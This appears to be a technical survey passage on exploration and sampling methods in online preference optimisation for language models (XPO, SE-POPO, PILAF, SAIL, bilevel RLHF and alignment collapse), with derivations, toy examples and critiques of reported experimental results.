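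If the elements were useful only together, like two steps of a proof that fails unless both are correct, labels on partial answers would give no guidance, and the learner would again have to wait for a one-in-a-million response. Xie and colleagues use proofs as their example of responses a model is unlikely to produce by chance.

On-policy sampling should explore well for qualities such as tone and clarity, because a policy can improve them gradually. It is much less reliable for finding rare answers that earn reward only when complete. A stronger model's responses can supply such answers, which is one reason a weak policy may need diverse outside data early in training.

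### Paying the policy to try unfamiliar responses

Exploration bonuses try to find rare responses without another model. Xie and colleagues add one term to the DPO loss and call the method exploratory preference optimization (XPO). In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. The next policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\ +\ \sum_i \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\,\text{pair } i)$$

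where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy often gives, which leaves more for everything else. If an unfamiliar response turns out to be good, the policy has found something useful. If it is bad, the new labels correct the policy.

In the example with G and X, suppose training can choose only between the reference policy and the best policy. The first pair almost certainly contains X twice, so the DPO loss can't separate the two policies. The bonus term is about 0 for the reference policy and $-6.2\alpha$ for the best policy, which rarely gives X. Minimising the total loss therefore selects the best policy after one round, and the next response is almost certainly G.

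Real language models have far more than two possible responses, and making familiar ones less likely could produce nonsense. The guarantee for XPO therefore depends on how widely the policy might need to explore. Xie and colleagues measure this with coverability, the coverage of all candidate policies under the best possible sampling distribution. With two responses, coverability is at most 2, because one could sample each half the time.

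The number of samples XPO needs grows with coverability and has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. However, this guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which probably gets harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

"Exploratory Preference Optimization" tests its algorithm, XPO, on a Llama-3-8B model in three rounds, using the same number of responses as ordinary iterative DPO. Its results table also includes an existing model that used four times as many responses, because it was trained on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt.

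| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Best and worst of eight | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO beat iterative DPO by a little over two points on the two chat benchmarks, but rerunning with a different random seed can change those scores by three or four. The experiment also departed from the theory by sampling both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn can prevent adequate exploration at small $\beta$, and by setting the bonus to zero in the last round. Drawing more samples and keeping the extremes gave a larger improvement on two of the three benchmarks.

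### When one response wins every time

Sampling one response from the reference policy causes a different problem when rewards vary widely. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards of 8 and 10, and the reference policy's response has a reward of 0. The first candidate loses to the reference response about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000. Labellers would need many thousands of comparisons to tell the candidates apart this way. If they compared the two directly, they would prefer the better one 88% of the time.

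*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Chen and colleagues cited earlier) points out that, for this reason, the sample requirements in previous guarantees all grow exponentially with the reward range. XPO's requirement includes a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is now the reward range.

The SE-POPO method replaces the second sampler in stages. It starts with the reference policy as the opponent, trains a policy that beats it, uses that policy as the next opponent, and repeats this about $R$ times. Each stage needs to improve the reward by only a constant amount, so the opponents stay close enough for the labels to be informative. The exploration bonus also changes to favour rewards under which the policy would often beat its current opponent, instead of rewards that are high.

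SE-POPO's sample requirement grows with $R^7$. Doubling the range $R$ from 10 to 20 multiplies $R^7$ by 128 and $e^{4R}$ by about $2\times10^{17}$. The proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, although an extension relaxes this assumption.

The experiments used a simpler bonus because the full version, which needs new samples during every update, was too slow. All three methods in the table trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds. The labeller used in training also scored the first two columns, while the benchmark's own judge scored the last, with a correction for length.

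| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 91.30 | 36.10 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 91.80 | 38.23 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 92.42 | 40.12 |

SE-POPO gains four points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about one point when training and evaluation use the same labeller, which Chen and colleagues argue is the fairest test. The exploration bonuses also made responses slightly longer.

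A separate comparison gives some support for taking both responses from the current policy. With iterative DPO, this produced a 91.24% win rate against the original model after three rounds, compared with 89.44% when one response came from the reference policy. After two rounds the difference had been only 0.12 points. The reference policy's responses probably became too easy to beat. (Feng and colleagues' PILAF also changes how the two responses are sampled, but its aim is to improve the direction of each update.)

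### Choosing responses and prompts in advance

If developers know the relevant features, they can plan a dataset that covers all of them. Kim and colleagues adapt G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that chooses samples to minimise the largest uncertainty about any response. They draw half of each batch from this fixed design and half from the current policy.

In the example with G and X, the design would choose each response half the time, so G would appear within a few samples. In general, two rounds are enough, and the number of samples grows with $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ for $d$ features, regardless of the starting policy's coverage. Here $\varepsilon$ measures error mainly in the features that vary under the best policy.

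The method requires knowing that G exists, because it computes a separate design for every prompt over all its possible responses, which nobody can list for a language model. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments don't include this sampler, so its practical gain is unknown.

The design also determines which prompts are labeled. Suppose a reward model already predicts the labels almost perfectly on 95% of prompts. A random set of 1,000 prompts would contain only about 50 from the remaining 5%, while a method that selects prompts by uncertainty could use nearly all its labels on that 5%. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one such method, active preference optimization, in 2024. Chen and colleagues place it among the methods that don't scale to modern language models, because its measure of uncertainty is designed for linear models.

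Choosing the most uncertain prompts can also waste labels if the method mistakes disagreement among labellers for uncertainty about the reward. When two responses are equally good, labellers will split 50–50 however many of them developers ask. Extra labels help most where the reward itself is still uncertain, so a useful method has to distinguish the two.

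## Does learning from on-policy pairs move the policy the right way?

A DPO update on a single pair moves the policy the right way. It widens the gap between the two responses if the policy underestimates how much better one is than the other, and narrows the gap if the policy overestimates it. But some pairs count for far more than they should. Feng and colleagues show that, as a result, the average update doesn't point in the direction that raises the oracle objective $J$ fastest when both responses come from the current policy. They propose a sampling method, policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback (PILAF), to correct this.

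### Two gradients with different weights

Take two responses to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$. Let $\Delta^*$ be the true gap between their oracle rewards and $\hat\Delta$ the learned gap between their implicit rewards. Labellers prefer $a$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta^*)$, while the policy predicts $\sigma(\hat\Delta)$. The DPO update depends on the difference between these probabilities:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\hat\Delta)\big)\,g\Big], \qquad g=\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,a)-\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,b)$$

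Here $g$ is the change in parameters that widens the learned gap fastest. The formula holds the sampling distribution fixed, although changing the policy also changes which pairs are sampled next. The next section covers that effect.

The gradient of $J$ looks very similar. The KL penalty equals the policy's average implicit reward, so $J$ is the average of $r^*-\hat r_\theta$ over the policy's responses. To raise $J$, training should make a response more likely if its $r^*-\hat r_\theta$ is above average. Since the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ is $\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta/\beta$, the gradient of $J$ is $1/\beta$ times the covariance between $r^*-\hat r_\theta$ and $\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta$. A covariance is half the average product of the differences between two independent samples, so

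$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta^*-\hat\Delta\big)\,g\Big]$$

Apart from a constant, the only difference is that DPO passes both gaps through the sigmoid before subtracting them.

Suppose one pair has a true gap of 1 and a learned gap of 0, and another has a true gap of 5 and a learned gap of 4. Both errors are 1, so both pairs have the same weight in the gradient of $J$. The DPO gradient instead weights each pair by the error in its predicted probability. Correcting the first pair changes that probability from 50% to 73%, which gives a weight of 0.231. Correcting the second changes it only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which gives a weight of 0.011, so DPO counts the first pair about 20 times as much.

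The error in the wide-gap pair still affects the policy's behaviour. With $\beta = 0.5$, an error of 1 in the learned gap makes the odds between the two responses wrong by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, whether the true gap is 1 or 5.

### How PILAF rebalances the pairs

The slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma'$, causes the imbalance. If developers sampled each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$, wide-gap pairs would come up often enough to make up for their low weights. For small errors,

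$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\hat\Delta)}{\sigma'(\hat\Delta)} \approx \Delta^*-\hat\Delta$$

which is the weight in the gradient of $J$.

PILAF gets these proportions from the identity $1/\sigma'(z) = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$. Ordinary pairs from the current policy supply the constant 2. For the rest, one response comes from an optimistic version of the policy and the other from a pessimistic version:

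$$\pi^+\propto \pi_\theta\, e^{\hat r_\theta}, \qquad \pi^-\propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-\hat r_\theta}$$

The optimistic version gives more of the responses that training has already made more likely, and the pessimistic version gives fewer of them.

In the running example with $\beta = 0.5$, the versions of the trained policy are as follows.

| Response | Starting policy | Pessimistic | Current | Optimistic |
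|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 34% | 66% | 86% |
| B | 30% | 38% | 27% | 13% |
| C | 60% | 28% | 7% | 1% |

Only 10% of ordinary pairs compare A with C, the two responses furthest apart in reward. That share rises to 24% when one response comes from the optimistic policy and the other from the pessimistic one. The share comparing A with B hardly changes, from 35% to 37%.

The next table shows how much each pair counts once sampling frequency is included. The PILAF column leaves out a constant that is the same for every pair.

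| True gap | Learned gap | Gradient of $J$ | Plain on-policy DPO | DPO with PILAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | −0.011 | −1.70 |
| 0 | 5 | −5 | −0.493 | −74 |

For the two pairs discussed earlier, PILAF reduces the ratio from 20 to about 1.4. But the approximation is good only for small errors. When the learned gap is too wide, PILAF overcorrects, by a factor of about 15 in the last row.

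Feng and colleagues prove that the remaining difference between the gradients grows with the square of the errors. Their upper bound on this difference also includes the factor $1+e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible size of a reward; at $R = 5$, the factor is about 22,000. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* and warn that training may slow or diverge if rewards are large or the fit is poor.

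### Sampling one token at a time

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute the optimistic and pessimistic policies exactly, so PILAF adjusts the policy's logits at each token. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the current and reference policies, each round of training works like this:

1. For half the prompts, chosen at random, sample both responses from the current policy.
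2. For the other half, generate one response with logits $(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}$ and the other with $(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$.
3. Ask the labeller to compare the responses in each pair, and train the policy on the labels with the usual DPO loss.

Suppose two tokens' logits differ by 2 under the current policy and are equal under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimistic version increases the difference to 2.2, which raises the more likely token's probability from 88% to 90%. The pessimistic version reduces the difference to 1.8, which lowers that probability to 86%. These shifts are small, but they can add up over a response of several hundred tokens.

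Each optimistic or pessimistic token requires running both models, so PILAF uses on average 1.5 times as much compute as plain sampling to generate a pair, with the same number of labels. Feng and colleagues also describe a version for PPO, which uses the separate reward model's scores to define the two modified policies, but their experiments use DPO.

Fixing the mixture at half and half is another approximation. In theory, the share of optimistic–pessimistic pairs should be higher when implicit rewards vary more between responses, and it would be 60% in the running example. Feng and colleagues justify the equal split by noting that $e^{\hat r_\theta}$ stays close to 1 when $\beta$ is small enough. But then every implicit reward is close to zero, so every learned gap is too, and the sigmoid has almost the same slope for all pairs. The equal split is therefore most accurate when differences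 in slope need the least correction.

### Does PILAF train better language models?

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the base model on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then used Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, both to simulate the labeller and to score the trained policies. They kept $\beta = 0.1$ throughout.

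The PILAF paper compared its method with three other ways of choosing pairs. Plain sampling took both responses from the current policy. Best-of-eight generated eight responses and kept the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. XPO, the hybrid method, took one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.

| Method | Iterative: reward | KL | $J$ | Online: reward | KL | $J$ |
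|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

(The paper gives the hybrid method's online $J$ as −8.96, but its reward and KL divergence imply −8.07. The method comes last either way.)

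PILAF achieved the highest $J$ in both settings, mostly by staying closer to the reference policy. In the online runs, its reward was only 0.08 higher than with plain sampling, while its lower KL divergence added 0.61 to $J$. In the iterative runs, about three-quarters of the improvement in $J$ came from lower divergence.

The weights may explain this. When the policy has moved too far from the reference policy, some learned gaps are wider than the true ones. Plain DPO barely corrects a learned gap of 5 when the true gap is 4, whereas PILAF corrects it strongly. But best-of-eight and the hybrid method also reduced the divergence, so lower divergence alone isn't evidence that PILAF aligned the gradients. Pairing responses that differ more may have been enough to reduce it.

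In a harder test, online training started from a policy that had overfitted an off-policy dataset. PILAF finished with a $J$ of −6.19, compared with −7.28 for best-of-eight, −7.82 for the hybrid method and −7.93 for plain sampling. Its lead over plain sampling was more than twice as large as when training started from the normal policy. This fits the explanation above, since an overfitted policy probably has many learned gaps that are too wide.

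Feng and colleagues also found that PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training in the iterative setting. Using 40% fewer pairs would cut labeling by 40% but would cut the computing needed to generate responses by only about 10%, because each PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computing to generate.

The results tables include no measure of variation between runs, and all the experiments used one model size and one simulated labeller. The labeller's scale also matters, because the sigmoid distorts the weights most when rewards differ by several points. Gaps of that size were probably common, since average rewards differed by about five points between the iterative and online runs.

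### The same sampler from a different argument

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, had already arrived at nearly the same mixture by asking how quickly DPO converges. They studied a small set of responses with rewards between 0 and 1, a separate parameter for each response, and exact gradients. If the sampler chooses every response equally often, the largest error in any learned gap after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. With their mixed sampler, it is at most

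$$0.611^{\,2^T-1}$$

After five updates, these limits are 0.07 for equal sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. In a constructed three-response example, equal sampling can't achieve the faster kind of convergence. The mixed sampler is faster because its sampling frequencies cancel the sigmoid's slope. With a suitable step size, each update then removes the whole first-order error and leaves only an error proportional to the square of the previous one.

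With real labels, the gradients are noisy, and the mixed sampler is only guaranteed to reduce the error to about 14 times the noise level. The baseline is also equal sampling from a short list, rather than sampling from the current policy. Shi, Zhou and Du argue that on-policy DPO is equivalent to that baseline after a change in the underlying distribution, but their theorems don't directly cover on-policy DPO.

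Their practical sampler moves much further from the current policy than PILAF. Its optimistic version uses logits of $1.5h_\theta-0.5h_{\text{ref}}$ for every $\beta$, while PILAF with $\beta = 0.1$ uses $1.1h_\theta-0.1h_{\text{ref}}$.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with safety prompts and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with general prompts. The table shows win rates against the reference policy on held-out prompts after three rounds, averaged over three random seeds.

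| Source of the two responses | Safety prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The paper emphasises gains of 7.4 and 5.4 points over sampling from the reference policy. Most of this came from switching to the current policy, which added 5.0 and 4.5 points. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point gain is well within the variation between seeds. As in the PILAF experiments, the same reward model labelled the pairs and evaluated the results.

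The experiments also depart from the theory. The paper's formula for the share of optimistic–pessimistic pairs gives 96% for the safety prompts and 61% for the general ones, but the runs used 70% and 100%. The general-prompt runs therefore used only optimistic–pessimistic pairs, which did not give a stable advantage in the paper's simulations.

Feng and colleagues left this sampler out of their comparison because it has more settings to tune. The two papers therefore support the same idea on different models, but neither replicates the other.

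### Is the low weight a mistake?

There is a good statistical reason for DPO to give wide-gap pairs little weight. When one response almost always wins, as with the easily beaten reference responses in the previous section, labels provide little information about the size of the gap. Feng and colleagues make this point themselves, and show more generally that a comparison helps most when the two responses have similar rewards but pull the policy's parameters in very different directions.

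PILAF gets less information from the average wide-gap label but compensates by collecting more such labels. Near the best policy in the running example, the standard large-sample formula implies that the exact version of PILAF needs about 23% fewer labels than plain sampling for the same shortfall in $J$. One reason is that it draws the same response twice in 41% of pairs, compared with 51% for plain sampling.

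It can also waste labels. Suppose that in half of the policy's pairs, exactly one response contains a serious factual error that costs it 4 points. The policy has learned this gap correctly but still needs to learn about tone, which varies independently of the errors. Exact PILAF would draw 93% of its pairs from those with an error in one response, and the error would decide 98% of the labels on them. Learning about tone to the same accuracy would take about four times as many labels as with plain sampling. (Fixing the mixture at half and half reduces this to about 1.7 times.)

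The PILAF paper's theorem doesn't rule out a better sampler, although the paper calls its method optimal. The paper proves that the shortfall in $J$ eventually falls in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels. This holds for any oracle reward that the model can represent, but the constant in front of $d/n$ grows as implicit rewards become more spread out, as they do in the tone example.

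### Do both objectives lead to the same policy?

In the ideal case described earlier, where RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, the policy can represent the best policy and developers have unlimited labels on all relevant responses. Both gradients then vanish when every learned gap equals the true gap. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that ordinary online DPO converges to the true model in a simplified setting with linear models, and that better responses speed up convergence. Under these conditions, the misalignment between the gradients affects how quickly training reaches the best policy and how many labels it needs, but not the final policy.

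Even the effect on speed may be small with human labels. The sigmoid's slope falls by only 21% between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, so pairs within that range get similar weights. At a gap of 1, labellers pick the better response 73% of the time, which is about how often Anthropic's final reward model agreed with its crowdworkers. Reward models also make errors, so the true gaps may be wider, but many human comparisons are probably close. A simulated labeller with widely spread scores could make PILAF look more useful than it would be with people.

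PILAF also can't help at the beginning, when the current policy is still the reference policy. All learned gaps are then zero, and the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the policy are identical to it. Two pairs with true gaps of 1 and 5 should have weights in the ratio 1 to 5, but both plain sampling and PILAF give them 0.231 and 0.493, a ratio of about 1 to 2. This is why Feng and colleagues compared the methods only after a first round of plain sampling. Reweighting the current policy also doesn't solve the problem of finding responses that it almost never gives.

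### When on-policy training goes the wrong way

The misalignment is more serious if the policy can't fit every gap at once. Suppose two prompts each have a good and a bad response. The true gaps are 1 and 5, but the policy can only learn the same gap for both. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, $J$ is highest when the shared gap is 3, the average of the two.

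DPO matches the average probability instead. Labellers choose the good response 73.1% of the time for one prompt and 99.3% for the other, an average of 86.2%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.83. If the policy's current gap is 2.5, raising the gap would improve $J$, but on-policy DPO lowers it. More fresh labels would only make it more certain that the gap moves in the wrong direction.

PILAF makes no difference here. The learned gap is the same for both prompts, so both receive the same correction. A separate reward model that could represent both gaps would correctly learn them as 1 and 5, and training the policy on those rewards would bring the shared gap to 3.

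Shi, Song and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the best policy, RLHF with unlimited data still finds the best policy the model can represent, while online DPO may not, even with PILAF. If only the reward model is limited, DPO can do better because it avoids the reward model's errors. If both models have the same limits, online DPO can do better than either RLHF or offline DPO. Large language models are far more flexible than the policy in the example, but they still use the same parameters for different prompts, so improving the fit on one prompt can worsen it on another.

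Whether different samplers lead to the same best solution also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies IPO without assuming that a single reward explains every choice. IPO then favours responses according to how often they beat the responses that developers sample for comparison, so changing the sampler can change the best solution.

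Suppose people prefer response K to L 60% of the time, K to M 55% of the time, and L to M 95% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits these numbers, since the first and last imply that K should beat M about 97% of the time. If developers sample all three equally and the reference policy has no preference among them, L has the highest average win rate, at 62% against 55% for K. IPO therefore ranks L first, although people prefer K to each alternative. If 80% of samples are K and the rest are split equally, K ranks first, with an average win rate of 51.5% against 46.5% for L.

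In this case, sampling more from a policy that already favours K helps. But Chen, He and colleagues prove that repeated training can become unstable if sampling is highly on-policy and the updates are too aggressive. When preferences form a cycle, with K beating L, L beating M and M beating K, the policy can keep oscillating among the three. It can also collapse onto a few responses when preferences have a strong, consistent order. They find similar behaviour for DPO.

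## What is lost when each phase ignores the other?

The gradient comparison in the previous section held the sampling distribution fixed. In practice, each policy update changes the pairs that labellers see next, and their labels change the reward model that scores the next policy. Standard RLHF ignores both effects. It fits the reward model to the latest pairs as if they came from a fixed distribution, then trains the policy as if the reward model would never change.

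Several papers argue that training each phase without accounting for the other makes RLHF suboptimal, even with fresh preference pairs in every round, and they derive the gradients that this leaves out. Adding these gradients doesn't reliably help. It can make the policy worse in simple examples, and the experiments on language models don't isolate its effect.

### Why fresh data isn't enough

Suppose a café has 100 customers a day who each pay £3. If the owner assumes they will all stay, she will expect raising the price to £4 to increase daily takings from £300 to £400. But when she raises it, 40 customers leave and takings fall to £240. She now has fresh data, but if she assumes the remaining 60 customers will stay, another price rise looks profitable. To choose well, she has to predict how customers will respond to each price.

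Bilevel optimisation builds that response into the problem. A leader chooses first, anticipating a follower's best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. In RLHF, either phase can lead. If reward learning leads, its objective accounts for the fact that training will produce the best policy for the chosen reward, and that this policy will generate the pairs for labelling. If policy learning leads, its objective accounts for the fact that developers will retrain the reward model on the policy's responses.

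### When reward learning leads

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put reward learning in the lead. For any reward parameters $\phi$, let $\pi^*_\phi$ be the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$. The leader minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_2\sim\pi^*_\phi}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the usual likelihood loss, except that $\phi$ now determines the sampling distribution as well as the scores. The gradient therefore has an extra term for how changing the reward changes the sampled pairs.

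That part takes a lot of computation because it depends on how the best policy responds to a small change in the reward. Calculating that response requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every policy parameter. For a billion-parameter policy, the matrix has $10^{18}$ entries. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, not language models, and it needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task.

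*On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the matrix by comparing two policies. Developers would train one on the reward alone and the other on the reward plus a small amount of the leader's objective. The difference between them estimates the missing gradient. The theoretical guarantee of an error of $\varepsilon$ requires a number of samples that grows as $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many.

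Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, found a much simpler route for language models. A DPO policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward, so the follower's problem is solved and only one level remains:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{y_1,\,y_2}\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\;\ell(y_1,y_2;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a pair, averaged over the labels it might receive. The parameters $\theta$ appear in the loss and in both sampling probabilities, so the product rule gives

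$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell\,\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\;\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Ordinary online DPO uses only the $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ part of the gradient, which improves predictions on the sampled pairs. It omits the sampling gradient, which changes how often those pairs occur.

### Does the sampling gradient favour easy pairs?

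The sampling gradient lowers the loss by making high-loss pairs rarer and low-loss pairs, whose labels are easy to predict, more common. Even if the policy has learned every reward gap correctly, the average loss is 0.69 for two equally good responses, 0.58 for a true gap of 1, and 0.04 for a true gap of 5. The policy can therefore reduce the loss by generating an excellent response and a terrible one, whether or not users want the terrible one.

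For example, suppose a good response has an oracle reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, the reference policy produces each half the time, and $\beta = 0.5$. The table compares the policy that ordinary online DPO converges to with the policy that minimises the full loss.

| | Starting policy | Ordinary online DPO | Full loss minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good response | 50% | 88% | 76% |
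| Pairs that contain both responses | 50% | 21% | 37% |
| Average loss | 0.693 | 0.670 | 0.659 |
| Oracle objective, $J$ | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.687 |

Ordinary online DPO settles at the best policy, where its own gradient is zero but the gradient from changing which responses are sampled is not. A pair of identical responses always has a loss of 0.69, so the policy can lower the average loss by giving the bad response more often, which creates more pairs with a predictable winner. The joint solution, which follows both gradients, therefore gives users worse responses even though it predicts the labels better.

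Ding and colleagues interpret the sampling gradient more favourably, as encouragement to produce diverse pairs and explore efficiently. The example is consistent with that, since the share of pairs containing both responses rises from 21% to 37%. Greater variety can also help the policy learn during training. But developers can get diverse pairs from a separate sampler, as PILAF does, without changing which policy the training aims for.

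This problem comes from the leader's objective, so it also affects PARL's version of RLHF. Predicting labels well is a sensible objective when the pairs are fixed, but a leader that can also influence the pairs can achieve it by making the labels easier to predict.

### How well does SAIL work?

Ding and colleagues tested three versions of their method. One kept the dataset's responses but sometimes replaced their labels with the policy's predictions, so it didn't need the sampling gradient. The other two mixed in new responses from the policy, which made up about 30% of each mixture. To label the new responses, one used the policy's implicit reward and the other used a separate reward model.

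On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the three versions improved on DPO's win rate by 3.9, 11.6 and 11.4 points. The researchers then trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback. The win rates below are measured against the dataset's preferred responses, and the last column gives the extra training time on the Qwen model.

| Training | Phi-3 | Llama-3 | Extra time over DPO |
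|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 34.0% | – |
| Offline DPO | 34.2% | 39.1% | – |
| Dataset responses, policy's labels | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12% |
| New responses, policy's labels | 46.7% | 50.4% | 86% |
| New responses, reward model's labels | 42.3% | 47.2% | 189% |

The two versions with new responses did clearly better than offline DPO, which has neither fresh samples nor the sampling gradient. Earlier experiments had already found that fresh samples can produce gains without the gradient, so isolating the gradient's effect requires a comparison with ordinary online DPO on the same mixture of data. Ding and colleagues left iterative DPO out of their main baselines because of the compute it requires.

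The demonstration code in the paper's appendix also doesn't match the formula. In the formula, the sampling gradient makes both responses in a sampled pair less likely, by an amount that depends on the loss. The printed code divides the logarithm of the predicted label probability by the response's log-probability. Both numbers are negative, so the sign flips and the code makes both responses more likely. If a response has a log-probability of −200, the division also makes the effect 200 times smaller. If the experiments used this code, their gains are very weak evidence about the sampling gradient.

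### When the policy leads

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reverse the order. The policy leads, and the reward model follows by retraining on the policy's responses. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ stands for the reward model after retraining, the policy's objective is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

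Ordinary policy training changes $\theta$ while holding $\phi^*$ fixed. The chain rule adds the effect of $\theta$ on the future reward model, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering.

To find that effect, suppose the policy starts to give a particular response $y$ slightly more often. Retraining then gives $y$ more weight, and the reward model's parameters move by an amount proportional to

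$$\mathcal{I}(y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(y)$$

where $\ell(y)$ is now the reward model's loss on $y$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. Statisticians call $\mathcal{I}$ an influence function. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses, which measures how a change in the parameters would change the policy's average score. The full gradient of $F$ is then an ordinary policy gradient with a modified reward:

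$$\tilde r(y)=r_{\phi^*}(y)+\big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(y)\big\rangle$$

The added steering term measures how much the policy's average score would rise if the reward model were trained on more of $y$. Policy training that includes this term is "foresighted", and ordinary training, which leaves it out, is "myopic".

Gauthier and colleagues argue that myopic training can cause "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and developers then retrain the reward model on those responses. By the time retraining corrects one error, the policy has moved on to another. The reward model therefore keeps learning about the latest responses without ever learning enough to guide the policy to the best ones.

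### A toy case of collapse

Their simplest simulation replaces responses with lists of 50 numbers. Only three of the numbers matter, and the true reward has a peak of 10 where all three equal 2 and the rest are zero:

$$r^*(y)=10\,\exp\!\big(-0.3\,\lVert y-y_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\big)$$

The reward model is linear, $r_w(y)=w\cdot y$, so it can represent a slope but not a peak. A penalty of $0.1\lVert y\rVert^2$ replaces the KL term. Each round, the policy takes one step, and the reward model then updates its weights using the true reward of the new action.

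In the simulation, the myopic policy used the 47 irrelevant numbers more and more while its true reward fell. The foresighted version, which used a simplified steering term, ended close to the target.

The cause is easier to see in an idealised version where the policy always takes the best action for the current reward model. Suppose the reward model's weights point exactly towards the target, which is 3.46 from the origin. To give the target its correct score of 10, the reward model needs a slope of 2.89. The best action for that slope is 14.4 from the origin, far beyond the target, because a linear reward keeps rising past it. A reward model can therefore score the current response perfectly and still move the policy away from the target.

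If retraining is gradual, the process settles where the score is correct and the policy has no reason to move. With weight decay ignored, this happens at a distance $d$ that satisfies

$$0.2\,d^2=10\,\exp\!\big(-0.3\,(d-3.46)^2\big)$$

The solution is $d\approx 5.0$, where the true reward is only about 5. A foresighted policy would instead compare the rewards that the *retrained* reward model would assign to each distance. It would stop at about 3.35, where the true reward is 9.96.

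Errors in the initial direction make the myopic result worse. With a typical amount of noise in the starting weights, the same calculation gives a true reward of about 3.9. Gauthier and colleagues prove that in the idealised process, the actions never leave the line set by the starting weights. The reward model gets data on one action per round, always on that line, so retraining can't reveal that another direction is better. This part of the collapse comes from a lack of exploration, and a policy that tried more varied actions might avoid it.

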